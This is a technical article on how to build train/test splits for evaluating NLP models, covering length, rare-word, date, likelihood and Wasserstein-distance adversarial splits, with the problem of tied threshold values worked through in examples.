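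In these experiments, the models struggled mainly with the length of the output. Zavoral and colleagues found that the copying models usually began a long answer correctly but stopped too early. Variš and Bojar found a similar problem in translation, where models trained on short sentences produced short translations and a model trained on long ones produced translations up to ten times too long. For a model that generates text, the length of the correct output may therefore be a better feature to split on than the length of the input. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) splits by the length of the computation needed to evaluate an expression, regardless of prompt length. It also holds out some examples from below the threshold to test whether the model learned the task at all.

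A model can score low on long examples for reasons other than sentence complexity. Variš and Bojar joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on these translated long sentences about as well as one trained on genuinely long sentences, unless the joined sentences were no longer than 10 tokens. Much of the weakness therefore came from never having seen long examples in training, even simple ones.

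The probing classifiers write no text, so their low scores can't come from stopping too early. A more likely reason is that a sentence embedding has a fixed size, which makes a single word harder to recover when the sentence is long. If so, long sentences would be hard even for a classifier trained on some of them. Training on a random split and scoring only the long sentences in its test set would check this, but Søgaard and colleagues do not report that comparison.

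A difference in sentence length can also have no effect on accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, one of Larson and Shah's methods for separating dissimilar examples gave a split in which training sentences averaged 7.2 words and test sentences 15.3. A classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly, but sentiment accuracy was the same as on a random split.

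Where length does matter, splitting at a length threshold can reveal differences that a random split hides. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested two Transformers on a task that involved following a series of swaps. Both scored 100% on new examples within the training lengths. On series of 11 to 19 swaps, the one that applied the same layer repeatedly scored 90.6% and the other scored 28.1%. On series of 20 to 40, they scored 4.6% and 0%, so a more extreme threshold would have hidden most of the difference.

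### Rare words

For the rare-word split, Søgaard and colleagues moved every sentence containing any of the dataset's rarest words to the test set, again until it held about a tenth of the data. None of those words then occurs in the training set. Scores fell on both tasks, though less than with the longest sentences. Because the rule involves no chance, it gives only one split, so it can't show how much the score would vary between splits.

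The rule is also more likely to select long sentences. If one word in a hundred is rare and rare words are spread evenly, a sentence of 10 words has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a sentence of 30 words about 26%. Sentence length may therefore explain some of the drop in word classification from 0.520 to 0.339.

Ranking by the share of rare words removes this advantage. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) ranks the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103 by the share of their one- to four-token sequences that occur only once in the data. The dataset's original test set shares much of its vocabulary with the training set. This ranking works well for whole articles. With single sentences, it can favour short ones instead, since one rare word in a four-word sentence makes a share of 25%. Comparing only sentences of similar length avoids both problems.

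A word can also be rare in the dataset but common elsewhere. To study rare words in their own splits, Godbole and Jia counted a word as rare if it occurred at most once per million words, according to a frequency list for American English. Such a list is better for studying unusual language in general, while counts from the dataset are better if the concern is words missing from the training set.

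### Date, source and popularity

Splitting by date predates the 2021 paper by Søgaard and colleagues. They acknowledge that Karimi and colleagues discussed it in 2015, along with splits based on neighbouring examples, which resemble the 2021 paper's adversarial splits.

Splitting by date avoids having to guess which property of the data will change. Newer examples bring new topics, words and habits together, much as they will after the model's release. A date split can also capture a change in the relation between input and output, like the move from "U.S." to "US" in headlines. However, a drop in the score doesn't show which change caused it. Part of the drop may come from training on old data, and retraining on the newest examples before release would reduce that part. Chemists also use time splits. Larson and Shah describe training on past compounds and testing on later ones, since the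 practical task is to predict the properties of new compounds.

Sources and authors have no natural order, so they cannot be split at a threshold. Instead, one holds out whole newspapers, websites, writers or, for recordings, speakers until the test set is large enough. This suits a model that will handle text from publishers or people not in its training data. But each source has its own topics, style and sometimes annotators, so the result may depend heavily on which source is in the test set. Holding out several sources in turn shows how much the result varies.

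Page popularity is a more recent choice. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, collected 500 questions about Wikipedia pages for each of 31 languages. They put questions about the most visited pages in the development set and questions about the least visited in the test set, while roughly preserving the mix of answer types, such as names and years. Eleven language models scored an average of 24 on the development set and 21 on the test set. Hupkes and Bogoychev had worried that the split would have no effect, since developers often train on all of Wikipedia, including the rarely visited pages.

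Models do worse on the obscure subjects in this split, but their scores don't measure how well they would do on subjects absent from their training data, because this split, unlike the others here, doesn't control what the models trained on.

### Likelihood under a language model

Instead of choosing one kind of unusual text, Godbole and Jia let a language model decide what is unusual. A language model gives a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities:

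s(x) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the example x. The less expected the wording, the lower s(x). They built the splits as follows, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019:

1. Divide the dataset at random into three parts. Fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further) on two of them and use it to score the third, and repeat until every part has scores. This way GPT-2 never scores an example it was fine-tuned on.
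2. If the input is a pair of texts, score the second given the first. A question about a passage is unusual if it is unexpected for that passage.
3. Put the examples with the lowest scores in the held-out set, up to the wanted share.
4. Adjust for the labels, and divide the held-out set at random into development and test sets.

A simpler version skips the fine-tuning and gives GPT-2 a short prompt, such as "write a database question:", before each example.

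The score depends on length because every extra token adds a negative number or zero. If each token has a probability of one in ten, the score of a 20-token text is twice as negative as that of a 10-token text. To control for this, Godbole and Jia grouped the examples by similar length and held out the least likely fraction of each group. They had also considered perplexity, which averages over the tokens, but this overcorrected and short examples ended up in the held-out set, possibly because the first words of a sentence are the hardest to predict.

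The method was tested on three datasets. In SPIDER, the model turns a question into a database query. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last two columns give the increase in error rate over the random split.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Likelihood split | With length control | Rise in error | Rise with length control |
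|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 59% | 34% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 93% | 104% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 33% | 35% |

Length explains part of the split's difficulty on SPIDER, where holding out the longest questions reduced accuracy to 50.0%. It doesn't explain why the SNLI and BoolQ splits are hard, since controlling for length made them slightly harder.

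The three increases are not directly comparable. SNLI had the largest percentage increase, but its error was already small, and performance on SPIDER fell by more points. The models also differ, and with ELECTRA-large the error on BoolQ rose by only 20%. The shares held out for development and testing differ too, at about 4% of SNLI, 26% of SPIDER and 40% of BoolQ. The examples in a smaller share are more unusual on average, which alone may account for some of the differences.

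Godbole and Jia reversed the split, training on the unlikely examples and testing on the likely ones, to check whether any split by likelihood would be hard. T5-base then reached 83.9% on SPIDER and ELECTRA-large reached 96.7% on SNLI, both better than on a random split. The difficulty therefore lies in the unlikely examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are hard because they are rare or for some other reason.

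On SPIDER, the likelihood split is also harder partly because unusual questions tend to need more complicated queries. In the development set of the version with prompts, 25% of the queries belonged to the hardest of four levels, compared with 16% for the random split. Godbole and Jia took T5-base's accuracy at each level on the random split and reweighted it to match the new mix. This predicted that accuracy would fall from 80.6% to 77.2%, but it fell to 64.8%, so harder queries explain only about a fifth of the drop. They acknowledge that the properties they studied don't fully explain what makes the splits harder. A likelihood split can therefore show that a model has trouble with unusual text, but it is less useful for finding out why.

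### Why not hold out what a model gets wrong?

If the aim is a hard test, a more direct method is adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that are easy for some model. Despite the name, it doesn't produce an adversarial split, because it selects examples by a model's answers and not by divergence.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied adversarial filtering to the evaluation data of four language datasets, using 18 models as filters. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its embeddings of random parts of the training data. They then deleted the evaluation examples that these classifiers usually got right and repeated the process on the rest.

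The filtered data were harder. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, where guessing would get about a third right, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the filter. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. Stronger filters left more examples on which the human annotators had disagreed, as expected, because a good model will often get a mislabelled example "wrong".

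Godbole and Jia argue that likelihood splits are fairer because their score measures how expected an example's wording is, not whether GPT-2 solved it. If the method put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, GPT-2 should fall further behind other models than it does on a random split. On SPIDER, it was 9.3 points behind T5-base on the random split and between 8.8 and 11.4 points behind on the four likelihood splits made with the same GPT-2 model. This is good evidence against a large penalty, though it comes from one dataset, and the gap widened by about two points on one of the splits.

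Godbole and Jia also point out that human accuracy on SNLI fell by at most 5.1 points on their splits, while in an earlier study of filtering it fell from 88% to 78% on the hardest version. This comparison is less convincing, because likelihood splits are also much easier for models than heavily filtered data. On the split where people lost 5.1 points, ELECTRA-large lost 8.4, so some of its drop probably came from sentences that people also find unclear. When Godbole and Jia read a model's errors on SNLI, they found a few wrong or ambiguous labels and some misspellings that changed the meaning of a sentence. Anyone who holds out the least likely examples should read some of them before attributing the errors to the model.

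## Finding out whether a threshold exists

To hold out the longest sentences as a test set, Søgaard and colleagues looked for a length threshold that about 10% of the data exceeded. Such a threshold is easy to find when sentence lengths vary widely and no single length is very common. Many other features take only a few values, so there may be no threshold that produces a test set close to the desired size.

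### Steps in the reachable shares

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 words and knows how many morphemes each contains. Morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of a word, so "model" has one and "modeling" has two (model + ing). The researcher wants to train a program on words with few morphemes, test it on words with many, and put 40% of the words in the test set. The last column shows the share of words that would go in the test set if it included every word with at least the number of morphemes in that row.

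| Morphemes | Words | Share of all words | Test share with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 35% | 100% |
| 2 | 420 | 42% | 65% |
| 3 | 180 | 18% | 23% |
| 4 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

The possible test shares are 65%, 23% and 5%. Morpheme counts are whole numbers, so no threshold gives a share between 23% and 65%, and a 40% test set is impossible.

In general, let p(v) be the share of examples with the value v, and S(v) the share with the value v or higher. Raising the threshold from v to the next value removes all the examples tied at v from the test set at once:

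S(next value) = S(v) − p(v)

The reachable shares therefore drop in steps from 100% to 0%, and the size of each step is the share of examples tied at one value. In the example, the words with two morphemes make the share drop from 65% to 23%, so no threshold gives the target of 40%.

Most researchers would accept a test share close to the target, say within e on either side. Some threshold is certain to achieve this if no single value holds more than 2e of the data. The target always lies on some step, and if that step is at most 2e high, one of its two ends is at most e away. For a test share of 40%, give or take 5 points, it is enough that no value holds more than 10% of the words. (The target must also be more than e away from 0% and 100%, or the nearest end might leave one side empty.)

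A dataset can fail this condition and still have a suitable threshold. The researcher could hold out exactly 23% of the words even though 42% of them share one value. The researcher can find out for certain by counting the examples at each value, adding up the counts from the highest value down, and checking how close the running total comes to the target. This requires no training, so it is worth doing.

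People who rank scientific papers by citations have the same problem. Waltman and Schreiber (2012), in *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators*, looked for the most cited 10% of the articles published in 1999 in each of seven fields. In mathematics, 9.6% of the articles had more than five citations and another 3.6% had exactly five, so the top group could be 9.6% or 13.2% of the field. Ties do less harm when the counts are high and spread out. In biochemistry and molecular biology, only 0.4% of the articles were tied at the threshold of 39 citations.

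Difficulty ratings have much larger steps. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3. The top level alone makes up about 27% of the problems, so a split by level can't hold out only the hardest 10%. The paper puts the threshold between levels 3 and 4, which makes about 55% of the problems "hard". A feature with two values allows only one split. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,143 high-school science questions and 603 college ones, so holding out the college questions always gives a 35% test set.

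The limit applies to any block of examples that has to stay together. In *Critical Mass*, Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one group of linked molecules in a library of 227,690 was so large that no test set could exceed 4.5%.

### A search in eleven languages

Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, ran into this problem with real words. They studied programs that divide words into morphemes, and mainly asked whether a comparison of such programs on one small dataset would hold on others. They took words from 11 languages in six language families and drew random datasets of 500 to 4,000 words, both with and without replacement. They drew 50 datasets for each combination of language, size and sampling method, which makes 4,100 datasets in 82 settings. They then randomly split each dataset into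 training and test sets five times, in a ratio of 3:2.

They also wanted to try a heuristic split, and they based their choice of feature on regressions on the random splits. The two properties of a split that best predicted the scores were the share of morphemes in the test set that also occurred in the training set, and the average number of morphemes per word in the training set relative to the test set. The second had a significant effect in nine of the 11 languages, so they searched each dataset for a number of morphemes per word that would divide it about 3:2, with the words above that number in the test set.

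Most of the datasets had no such threshold. The exceptions were in Wixarika, an indigenous language of Mexico, and some of the Finnish settings. In the best Wixarika setting, with 1,000 words and no repeats, 35 of the 50 datasets could be divided. In the best Finnish setting, with 500 words and repeats allowed, 11 could. Even if every setting in each language had matched that language's best, only 206 of the 4,100 datasets, or about 5%, could have been divided.

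Liu and Prud'hommeaux don't explain why these two languages did better. The number of morphemes per word doesn't seem to be the reason. Wixarika packs many morphemes into a word, which should give the staircase more steps, but so do Nahuatl and Yorem Nokki, which were not among the exceptions. Neither was Russian, whose datasets had more morphemes per word on average than the Mexican ones. A likelier explanation is that one of the steps in Wixarika happens to end near 40%. In a random sample of 500 words, a true share of 40% typically comes out about two percentage points too high or too low, so if a step ends close to the edge of what the search accepts, some samples will pass and others will fail by chance.

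The split was easiest to make for Wixarika, but there was also the least reason to make it there, because Wixarika is one of the two languages in which the relative number of morphemes had no significant effect on the scores.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux conclude that success with a heuristic split "requires that the same data could be split based on heuristics", and they advise future researchers to at least check whether it can. The 2021 paper recommended biased splits as a fallback without discussing when a dataset allows one. Liu and Prud'hommeaux could still make adversarial splits of their datasets, because adversarial splits don't need a threshold.

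They could have found more thresholds by accepting any ratio, but they insisted on one close to 3:2 so that they could compare heuristic splits with random ones. A different ratio would change the amount of training data, so if a program did better on one kind of split, nobody could tell whether that split was easier or the program had more words to learn from.

Two years later, Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, had the same problem when they compared splits for 19 languages. They wanted a 9:1 ratio and considered the length of the morphemes as well as their number. They found no threshold for most of their setups, so they dropped heuristic splits and compared only random and adversarial ones.

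Few words have very many morphemes, so the last steps of the staircase are low, which can make a 10% test set easier to get than a 40% one. But a smaller target also leaves less room for error. In the invented example, the shares on either side of 10% are 23% and 5%, so the nearest threshold gives a test set half the intended size.

Liu and Dorr suggest that heuristic splits may work for text classification, where one could divide sentences by number of tokens or distinct tokens. The 2021 experiment supports this, since it used a length threshold on all seven of its tasks.

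### What to do about ties

There are several ways around a missing threshold. Applied to the 1,000 words, with 40% still the target, they would work out like this:

| Remedy | Words in the test set | Training words | Test words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept another test share | Three or more morphemes | 770 | 230 |
| Break ties at random | Three or more morphemes, plus 170 random words with two | 600 | 400 |
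| Break ties by a second feature | Three or more morphemes, plus the 170 longest words with two | 600 | 400 |
| Use a finer feature | The 400 highest-ranked words | 600 | 400 |
| Hold out whole values without a threshold | One or four morphemes | 600 | 400 |
| Drop the middle band | Three or more morphemes, with two-morpheme words left out | 350 | 230 |

The simplest remedy is to accept a different test share, which leaves the rule unchanged. The smaller test set makes the score less precise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.6 points with 230 test words and 2.0 with 400. The training set also grows, but on a single dataset the researcher can easily correct for this by giving the random split the same 23% test share or by deleting 170 training words at random.

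This would have made the languages harder for Liu and Prud'hommeaux to compare, because each dataset would have had its own ratio. But they may have been too strict. In their regressions, dataset size had a much weaker effect on the scores than properties such as shared morphemes, when it had any effect at all. A moderate departure from 3:2 might therefore have changed the scores little, although they varied the size of whole datasets and never the ratio.

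Breaking ties at random gives the test set exactly the intended share of the data, but it makes part of the test a random split. Of the 400 test words, 170 have two morphemes, like many of the training words. If the program gets 90% of these right and 60% of the 230 words with more morphemes, it scores 73% overall, and a reader may mistake this for its accuracy on words with more morphemes than it was trained on. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups prevents this mistake.

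A single random draw also makes the score depend on which tied words end up in the test set. Waltman and Schreiber avoid the draw by counting tied papers fractionally. In their example, a field has 105 papers, of which 90 have no citations, ten have 10 citations each and five have 20. The top group is either 4.76% or 14.29% of the field, depending on whether it includes the ten tied papers. Some rankings use the larger group to cover at least 10%, while others use the smaller to stay at or below 10%. Waltman and Schreiber count each of the ten tied papers as 55% inside the top group, which gives (0.55 × 10 + 5) / 105, or exactly 10%.

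The researcher can repeat the draw, retrain each time and average the scores, so that every tied word has the same chance of being in the test set, 170 in 420, or about 40%. A single word can't be divided between the training and test sets, because a program that has trained on it has already seen the answer.

Breaking ties by a second feature avoids the random draw, but the second feature needs its own justification. When two papers have the same number of citations, SCImago, which publishes university rankings, puts the one from the more prestigious journal first. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang, 2013) objects that there is no rationale for this. One could just as well favour the paper from the lesser journal, since it earned its citations without the help of the journal's prestige.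 Similarly, moving the longest two-morpheme words to the test set makes sense if the program will have to handle longer words in use. Otherwise it adds an unwanted difference between the two sides of the split, and a random draw is better.

A finer feature has fewer ties to begin with. The likelihood scores described in the previous section are one example. Another comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, who wanted to sort questions by difficulty more finely than school grades or numbers of solution steps allow. They took the published results of thousands of language models on six datasets and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with this probability:

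P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half, and it rises as the model gets better or the question easier. Fitting this relationship to all the results at once gives every question a difficulty on a continuous scale. Kordi and colleagues could then sort the questions and cut them into ten equal groups, so the test set can be 10%, 20% or 40% of the data.

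However, the new feature may measure something else. Across questions, the correlation between these difficulty scores and the number of solution steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and −0.08 on MATH. Splitting MATH by these scores would therefore give a clean split, but one that has almost nothing to do with how a model copes with longer solutions.

Holding out whole values without a threshold can also reach shares that no threshold can. In the example, words with one morpheme and words with four together make up exactly 40%. Søgaard and colleagues tried something similar with randomly chosen sentence lengths and got about the same scores as with the standard split. Here the score would average over the simplest and the most complex words, and it is hard to see what a researcher would learn from that.

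Dropping the middle band means training on low values, testing on high ones and discarding what lies between. Hase and colleagues did this to study whether models trained on easy questions can answer hard ones. They set the cutoffs automatically at the 30th and 70th percentiles for fine-grained features, such as the number of words in a question, and by hand for coarse ones. In GSM8K, for instance, they counted problems with two or three solution steps as easy, four or five as medium, and six to eleven as hard. With hand-chosen cutoffs, the size of the hard group depended on how the feature was distributed. It was 16% of the GSM8K problems they tested on and 19% in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions.

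Removing the middle makes the two sides more distinct but leaves less data. Hase and colleagues were already short of hard questions because they also needed some to train a comparison model. When they fine-tuned a model or fitted a classifier, they used only 160 training examples so that enough hard questions remained for testing.

This remedy doesn't work for the 1,000 words. Removing the two-morpheme words discards 42% of the data and leaves 350 words for training and 230 for testing, which is almost exactly 3:2. But every training word then has a single morpheme, so the program would learn never to divide a word and would get every test word wrong.

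### When the feature predicts the label

That split fails because the number of morphemes is part of the correct answer. A feature of the input can cause the same trouble if it is closely related to the label. Suppose a shop wants to sort 1,000 customer messages into thanks, questions and complaints, and holds out all messages of more than 40 words:

| Label | All messages | Training (up to 40 words) | Test (over 40 words) |
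|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Question | 520 | 500 | 20 |
| Complaint | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The test share is exactly 20%, so a search for a threshold would accept this split. But the short messages include no complaints, so a classifier trained on them can't predict that label. Even a perfect classifier of thanks and questions would score only 10% on the test set. This score wouldn't measure how well it handles long messages, or how well it handles thanks, which don't occur in the test set.

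Godbole and Jia's remedy of ranking each label's examples separately works here. Holding out the longest fifth of each label puts 60 thanks, 104 questions and 36 complaints in the test set. This weakens the length contrast, because the training set now has 144 complaints of more than 40 words. The condition about ties must also hold within each label, which is harder when a label has few examples.

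Sometimes a measure of difficulty cannot rank the examples within a label. Hase and colleagues used the length of the correct answer as one of their measures, but not for StrategyQA, where the answers are all "yes" or "no". Every "yes" has the same length, as does every "no", so the only possible threshold would mean training a model on questions with one answer and testing it on questions with the other.

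Labels can also become unbalanced before the data is split. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) sets a minimum length for the passages it classifies as human-written or machine-written, because short ones are often ambiguous. At one of the settings tried, 71% of the British samples and 81% of the Swedish ones remained. According to the paper, a high minimum discards many texts and can upset the balance between the classes, whose texts differ in length. Anyone who removes examples to make a threshold work should recount the labels afterwards.

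## Building an adversarial split with the Wasserstein distance

Splitting at a threshold fails when too many examples share a value. The adversarial splits of Søgaard and colleagues avoid this problem by holding out a group of similar examples, which can be any size. However, the group is a randomly chosen neighbourhood, so it usually differs much less from the training data than a test set could.

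### The distance between two sets

To compute the Wasserstein distance, give the training set and the test set one unit of mass each, shared equally among their examples. The distance is the least average distance this mass must travel:

W(train, test) = min over π of Σ π(i, j) · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here d is the distance between two examples, and π(i, j) is the mass moved from training example xᵢ to test example yⱼ. With n training and m test examples, mass 1/n must leave each training example and 1/m must arrive at each test example. *An Applied Primer on Optimal Transport for Measuring Dataset Distance* (2026) gives the general version, with an integral in place of the sum, and calls the π that minimizes the total the optimal transport plan.

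Suppose a dataset has six sentences, with lengths of 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 23 words, and a researcher holds out the sentences of 5 and 8 words. Each of the four training sentences has a quarter of the mass, and each test sentence must receive half. One plan moves the mass of the 2- and 3-word sentences to the 8-word sentence, and that of the 20- and 23-word sentences to the 5-word sentence. The distances are 6, 5, 15 and 18 words, or 11 on average. Swapping the two destinations reduces them to 3, 2, 12 and 15, or 8 on average. No plan has a lower average, so the Wasserstein distance is 8 words.

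The better plan keeps the sentences in order, with the shorter training sentences going to the shorter test sentence. As Wikipedia's *Wasserstein metric* explains, this always works when every example is a single number, so there is no need to search through plans. The distance is then the area between two curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F(x) is the share of training examples with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the test set. If the researcher holds out the sentences of 20 and 23 words instead, every remaining training sentence has at most 8 words. F and G therefore differ by 1 from 8 to 20 words, which contributes 12 to the total Wasserstein distance of 17.

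### Why the most different split is hard to find

Six sentences have only 15 possible test sets of two, so a researcher can try them all. A thousand sentences have more than 10¹³⁹ possible test sets of a hundred. Søgaard and colleagues state that finding the one most different from the training set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. They refer to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, but give no proof.

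When sentence length is the only feature, a computer can find the best split quickly, even with a large number of candidates. At any given length, the difference between F and G depends only on how many of the sentences up to that length are in the test set. A program can go through the sentences from shortest to longest and keep only the best total so far for each possible number of test sentences. With a thousand sentences and a test set of a hundred, this takes about 100,000 steps.

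The shortcut works only when the examples lie on a line. Texts described by many features have no such order, and whether an example is worth holding out depends on which others are already in the test set. Søgaard and colleagues therefore used an approximation.

### The 2021 method

Their method has six steps:

1. Represent each text by numbers from which a program can compute the distance between any two texts.
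2. Build a ball tree, an index that speeds up the search for nearby texts.
3. Draw one text at random as the centre of the test set.
4. Hold out its k nearest neighbours, where k is the wanted size of the test set.
5. Use the remaining texts for training and development, then score the model on the test set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new centres, and average the scores over five runs.

A ball tree sorts the texts into nested groups and stores a centre and a radius for each group. If the closest possible member of a group is farther away than the neighbours found so far, the search can skip the whole group.

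The test set is the k neighbours in the written description, but the centre plus k neighbours (k + 1 texts) in the appendix's pseudocode. The difference hardly matters in practice. Someone who uses a standard library will probably get k texts including the centre, because a text's nearest neighbour in an index that contains it is the text itself, as scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* notes.

Søgaard and colleagues want a large Wasserstein distance between the training set and the test set, where each set is a distribution of texts. The ball tree instead uses Wasserstein distances between pairs of texts, so each text must itself be a distribution, for instance of the words in it. The steps above never compute the distance between the two sets, and rely on the assumption that a group of texts that are close to each other will be far from the rest.

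### Six sentence lengths

The six sentences show how well this assumption works. The distance between two sentences is the difference in their lengths, and the test set consists of the centre and its nearest neighbour.

| Centre | Test set | Distance between training and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 9.75 |
| 8 | 5, 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 20, 23 | 17 |
| 23 | 20, 23 | 17 |

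The distance averages 12.46 over the six centres. Over all 15 possible test sets, it averages 7.83, which is the expected value for a random split, and its maximum is 17. On average, the method therefore gets about halfway from a random split to the most different one. If it draws the 8-word sentence as the centre, the distance is barely larger than the random-split average.

Part of the reason is that the dataset is so small. Two sentences can't represent the other four well, so even a random split leaves the training and test sets far apart. Suppose instead that a large dataset has lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 words and that the test set holds 10% of it. The distance is then close to 0 for a random split, 25 for a neighbourhood in the middle of the range and 50 for one at either end. The average over random centres is 35, which is far above the distance for a random split but 30%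 below the maximum.

In both datasets, holding out the longest sentences gives the maximum Wasserstein distance. If length is the feature that matters, a simple length threshold therefore makes a more adversarial split than the Wasserstein method does.

The test set that differs most from the training set may not be a neighbourhood. If the sentence lengths are 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 19, holding out 1 and 19 gives the largest distance, 9. No centre produces that test set, because the nearest neighbour of either sentence is a 10-word sentence. The largest distance possible with this method is 6.75.

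A centre often falls in an ordinary part of the data, with training examples all around it, so these splits may not be the worst case, though Søgaard and colleagues call them "worst-case splits". This may be why their adversarial split was no harder than the standard one for German–English quality estimation.

### What the distance between two texts compares

The formula for W doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two examples, and the 2021 paper doesn't name the text features used for the adversarial splits. Anyone using the method has to choose both or accept the choices built into existing software.

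Larson and Shah's library, splytters, includes a version adapted from the 2021 method. According to its *API reference*, this version treats the numbers in each text's embedding as a one-dimensional distribution. To compare two texts, the code passes their lists of numbers to a standard function for the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. When the lists are equally long, this amounts to sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between numbers at the same rank.

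Sorting discards the information about which number belongs to which feature. Larson and Shah write that users can supply word counts instead of neural network embeddings. Word counts make the problem easy to see. The table compares three short texts by how often they contain four words. The last column also uses a Wasserstein distance, but it moves mass between words and treats any two different words as a distance of 1 apart.

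| Text | profit | goal | bank | match | Distance from A, sorted counts | Distance from A, moving words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, about finance | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, about football | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, about finance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

After sorting, the football text has the same counts as the first finance text, while the second finance text is farther away. Neighbourhoods under this distance therefore have little to do with topic.

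The Wasserstein distance between two texts depends heavily on their lengths. If neither text repeats a word, the distance is the difference in their word totals divided by the size of the vocabulary. Repeated words can increase the distance but never reduce it below that value. A neighbourhood of close texts would therefore contain texts of about the same length.

Another difference from the 2021 pseudocode is how splytters chooses the centre. It draws a random point, with each feature's value between the lowest and highest in the data, instead of drawing one of the texts. This point can lie in a region with no texts. In the example of six lengths, a point at 14 has the sentences of 8 and 20 words as its nearest neighbours. Holding these out gives a Wasserstein distance of 7.25, below the average for random splits.

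Suppose the texts are represented by word counts, the vocabulary has 1,000 words, and no text repeats a word. Each number in the random point then lies between 0 and 1 and averages one half, so the point resembles a text of about 500 words. Texts of 30 words are closer to it than texts of 10 words on practically every draw, so the longest texts end up in the test set. The split is then a length threshold that hardly varies with the seed, although the documentation describes it as varying "with the seed like a random split". Something similar may happen with neural embeddings, because a random point in so many dimensions usually has more extreme values than any real text.

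In their overview, Larson and Shah describe this method as holding out the "farthest region", but the code doesn't do that. They also leave the method out of their results tables. The library's version is only an adaptation, so this doesn't establish how the 2021 splits were made.

For splits by topic, a distance that depends on which words occur makes more sense. The word mover's distance refines the one in the last column of the table by treating words with similar meanings as closer together. *word movers distance in python* shows how to compute it. The program takes each word's share of each text and a table of distances between words, then finds the plan that moves the mass from one text's words to the other's with the smallest total distance.

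### A trial on three datasets

In *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice*, the developer ljvmiranda921 (2022) tried a reimplementation of the 2021 method on named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The datasets include WikiNEuRal, which consists of Wikipedia text; WNUT17, which consists of online discussions with unusual names; and CoNLL-2003, which consists of Reuters news from the 1990s. The table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of marked names that are right) and recall (the share of real names that the model finds).

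| Dataset | Standard split | Wasserstein split | Longest texts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiNEuRal | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| WNUT17 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The Wasserstein split was the hardest on two datasets and made almost no difference on the third, where splitting by length had a larger effect. On WNUT17, the model mainly missed more names: recall fell from 0.45 to 0.25, while precision fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

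These scores come without any measure of spread, which is a serious gap because the method starts from a random centre. A different centre might have given a large drop on CoNLL-2003 and a small one on WNUT17. The two kinds of split may also have had test sets of different sizes, since the accompanying library, ljvmiranda921's *vs-split* (2022), defaults to a test share of 20% for the Wasserstein split and 10% for the length split.

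ljvmiranda921 looked at some of the held-out CoNLL-2003 texts and noticed many numbers, such as prices, dates and sports scores. The post suggests that the search may have grouped texts by their word counts, and admits that some of the examples were cherry-picked.

A default setting in ljvmiranda921's library could have contributed. The library drops rare words before it counts the rest, with a threshold of 0.10. If this means words found in fewer than 10% of the texts, as it does in similar software, the counts cover little besides words like "the" and "of". Tables of football results contain hardly any of these words, so they would all have similar counts and land in the same neighbourhood.

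### Choices left to the user

Anyone who builds a split with the Wasserstein distance has several things to decide, even if the distance itself is "parameter-free", as Søgaard and colleagues describe it. They preferred it to other divergences partly for that reason.

The choice of representation matters most because it determines which texts count as similar. Like the feature for a heuristic split, it should reflect the change expected in use. To imitate a move to new topics, for example, the representation has to place texts on the same topic close together. Larson and Shah warn that the same method can produce different splits with different encoders (the networks that compute the embeddings), and that an encoder's biases determine which examples are separated. Reading twenty held-out texts is a quick way to find out what the texts in a neighbourhood have in common.

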